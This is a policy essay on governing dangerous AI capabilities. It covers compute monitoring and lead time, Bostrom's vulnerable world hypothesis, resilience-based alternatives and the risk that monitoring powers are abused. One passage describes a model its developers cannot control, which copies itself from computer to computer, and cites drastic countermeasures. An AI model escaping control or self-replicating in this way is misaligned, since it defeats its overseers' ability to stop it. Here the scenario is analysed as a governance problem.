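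Governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of the ability, for example by having developers keep new models private for a while, or by learning of the ability sooner. AI companies already run uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task such as making a biological weapon. Toner judged that the buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens had already begun, partly because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving meaningful help.

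Monitoring large developers could give this kind of early warning, since inspectors might learn of an ability months before the public did. Toner opposes long-term controls on access and thinks chip controls are useless against someone with eight chips in a basement. But she considers hardware checks potentially promising for verifying agreements between the United States and China on the most advanced systems.

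She is pessimistic about the world's chances, however, if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil. Someone might also find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer at all.

### Harms without a good defence

Extra time is worth less if nobody can build a defence. In computer security, the leader's better model can find a flaw and help repair it before a weaker model exploits it. In biology, though, Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable model of proteins might not find a cure for a poison that someone designed with a weaker model.

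The leader's advantage can also disappear. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and further improvement hardly matters. If some dangerous ability has a similar ceiling, followers will catch up with the leader, who could then defend only by running more copies of its AI. Some defences are also unpleasant. Protecting people from AI manipulation might involve reading their private messages.

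A model that its developers can't control would be a harder problem. They could hardly trust it to defend anyone, and if they left it switched off, cheaper training would eventually let someone less careful build another. Barnett cites a RAND report on how to stop an AI that copies itself from computer to computer without human help. The options include shutting down the global internet and disabling electronics on the ground with electromagnetic pulses set off high in the atmosphere. Even these might fail, because some data centres have shielding. Toner explicitly excludes this danger from her argument for adaptation.

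In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers the extreme case in which mass destruction becomes easy. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Humanity has not yet drawn one, but that may be luck. If physics had allowed people to make nuclear bombs from common materials, someone would have used them, and the police would usually have arrived too late.

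Bostrom argues that, in the worst case, surviving such a technology might require far stronger global governance and the ability to stop nearly anyone before they act. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a device that constantly records sound and video, and software alerts officials to suspicious behaviour. He recognises that a government could use the same system to oppress people.

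A model that ran on a few chips and could guide a novice through making a deadly virus would come close to this case. The main counterargument is that such a model would not be enough by itself. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that an attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments could control those without watching everyone's computer. Toner objects that surveillance of so many people would be ineffective as well as oppressive.

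Kapoor and Narayanan mostly dispute whether AI will make mass destruction that easy. If they are wrong, Bostrom's reasoning is hard to reject, although Toner's doubt that the surveillance would work still applies. A few years of monitoring large developers would not solve the problem Bostrom describes, but might give some warning that it was coming.

### What inspectors of large developers would miss

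The argument from lead time assumes that dangerous abilities come from the largest models, but some may come from small, specialised ones. Pilz and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Training it took only about 10^20 FLOP, or about three days' work for a single H100. Similar biological tools could help someone make a weapon, and training them would take far less compute than any threshold in the treaty proposals.

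Rules for large developers can also push customers and researchers to countries without inspectors. Developers who moved would usually have less compute, so they would start behind. But if inspections slowed the leaders, the others could catch up sooner.

A coordinated pause has the same weakness. Pilz and colleagues think it would probably work only while few developers have the dangerous ability. If the leaders stop for two years while everyone else continues, their lead shrinks by roughly two years. A long pause would therefore have to include more developers over time.

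### Abuse of monitoring powers

A government that knows who is training what, and where, could use that information against business rivals or political opponents. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that verification could "centralize information and power" and hinder innovation. It urges particular caution about devices that can enforce a rule as well as check it. Whoever can remotely switch off a country's AI chips has power over much of its economy, so the paper suggests requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

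Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, objects more broadly in *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024) that AI is a set of uses of computing, not a distinct technology that governments can regulate separately. Governing it, he writes, "requires systemic awareness of nearly all manifestations of computing", including chips, data, networks, cloud services and software. He expects some current proposals to be unworkable, or to concentrate so much power that they backfire on the people who proposed them.

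*What Role Can Compute Play in AI Governance*, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, describes a report that supports compute-based rules and recommends excluding small-scale AI and all non-AI computing, protecting privacy, and periodically reviewing which technologies the rules cover. The specialised chips in large AI data centres are easy enough to separate from phones and laptops.

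This answers Mueller fairly well while a dangerous model takes 29,000 H100s to train. When it takes 16, the exemption for small users covers the training runs the rules are meant to catch. Governments would then have to extend the system to ordinary businesses and universities, or admit that it no longer works. Officials who run a monitoring system seldom ask to close it. A treaty could prevent this by setting a minimum size for the sites inspectors may ever monitor, so that the system lapses instead of spreading once dangerous models can be trained at smaller sites.

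It also matters who holds the information. In September 2026, the leaders of more than 30 mostly European countries, led by Finland and Norway, called for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. They also proposed exploring a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses a dangerous threshold. Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, supports the testing but has doubts about the institution. He prefers the way the internet is governed, where one organisation develops technical standards, regional ones allocate addresses, and none is in charge of the whole network.

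Dividing the work would make it harder for any one government to misuse the system, and would leave more experts able to challenge the companies' claims. But it suits testing and research better than arms control, because rival states need a definite answer about whether the other side is cheating, and each extra organisation with access to a developer's secrets makes a leak more likely.

### The case for resilience

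Kapoor and Narayanan would put most of the effort into resilience, meaning the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They would accept modest controls on AI, such as testing before release, which could give defenders a head start. But they think restricting access can gain only a few months, because open-weight models closely follow the best closed ones. A government that wanted more time would have to license models, restrict open-weight releases and perhaps control researchers' travel.

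They also doubt that governments would stop there, since the next powerful technology would raise the same questions. In the 1990s, the US government treated encryption software as dangerous, restricted its export and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

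Their best evidence comes from computer security. On the early internet, malicious programs spread from machine to machine and caused billions of dollars of damage, and 15-year-olds could knock leading websites offline. Companies responded by improving their browsers and operating systems, repairing flaws faster and paying outsiders to report them. Governments did not respond by restricting access to computers. For years, anyone has been able to get programs that search for flaws far faster than people can, and defenders have made good use of them.

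This is good evidence about software, where a company can repair millions of computers with one update. It is weaker evidence about disease, since a vaccine takes much longer to make and distribute. The internet's early years were also survivable, and an engineered pandemic might not be.

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that resilience is also hard to put into practice, because it needs legislators, agencies, hospitals, schools and power companies to act together. Restricting a few AI companies is much easier to arrange. They call the US government's record on resilience so far underwhelming. In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation that will work on this problem, among others (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, and say that resilience "must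 become central". They also accept that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time.

### If monitoring fails early or late

Nobody knows how long monitoring would last, so it helps to compare the policies in a good case and a bad one. Suppose a large developer has just built a model with a dangerous ability. Suppose also, using invented figures, that good defences take three years to build and that someone will publish a model with the same ability in six months if nothing prevents it. A monitored agreement that also restricts releases would prevent that publication until the monitoring failed.

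| Policy | Monitoring fails after one year | Monitoring fails after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement now, defences only once it fails | Three years unprotected, starting in one year | Three years unprotected, starting in five years |
| Defences now, no agreement | Two and a half years unprotected | Two and a half years unprotected |
| Both now | Two years unprotected | Never unprotected |

An agreement without defences only postpones the dangerous period, and it could make matters worse if it led governments to feel safe. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that one breakthrough in cheap training could defeat a policy that depends on restricting access, and that a society without other defences would then suffer more.

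Building defences has the advantage that its results don't depend on how fast training gets cheaper, which researchers can't estimate to within a factor of ten. But monitoring makes the defences more valuable. When governments do both, each month the agreement lasts removes a month of danger, until the defences are ready. Even one year of successful monitoring reduces the unprotected time from two and a half years to two.

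If no defence is possible, the second policy achieves nothing and only delay helps. The agreement then gains six months in the bad case and four and a half years in the good one. That time is valuable in itself, and more so if researchers use it to find a defence after all or learn how to control the model.

Monitoring takes time to build as well. Governments could start counting chips fairly soon, but Harack and colleagues expect verification of data-centre computations to take about five years of serious work. Today's dangerous abilities will probably have spread by then, so the system's value would have to come from monitoring newer ones. Barnett adds that slowing AI down or steering it in a safer direction would take much the same equipment and inspections as a halt. Governments could therefore start building before they agreed on what to restrict. The investment makes less sense for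 a government that would accept weaker assurance, such as holding companies liable for harm after it happens.
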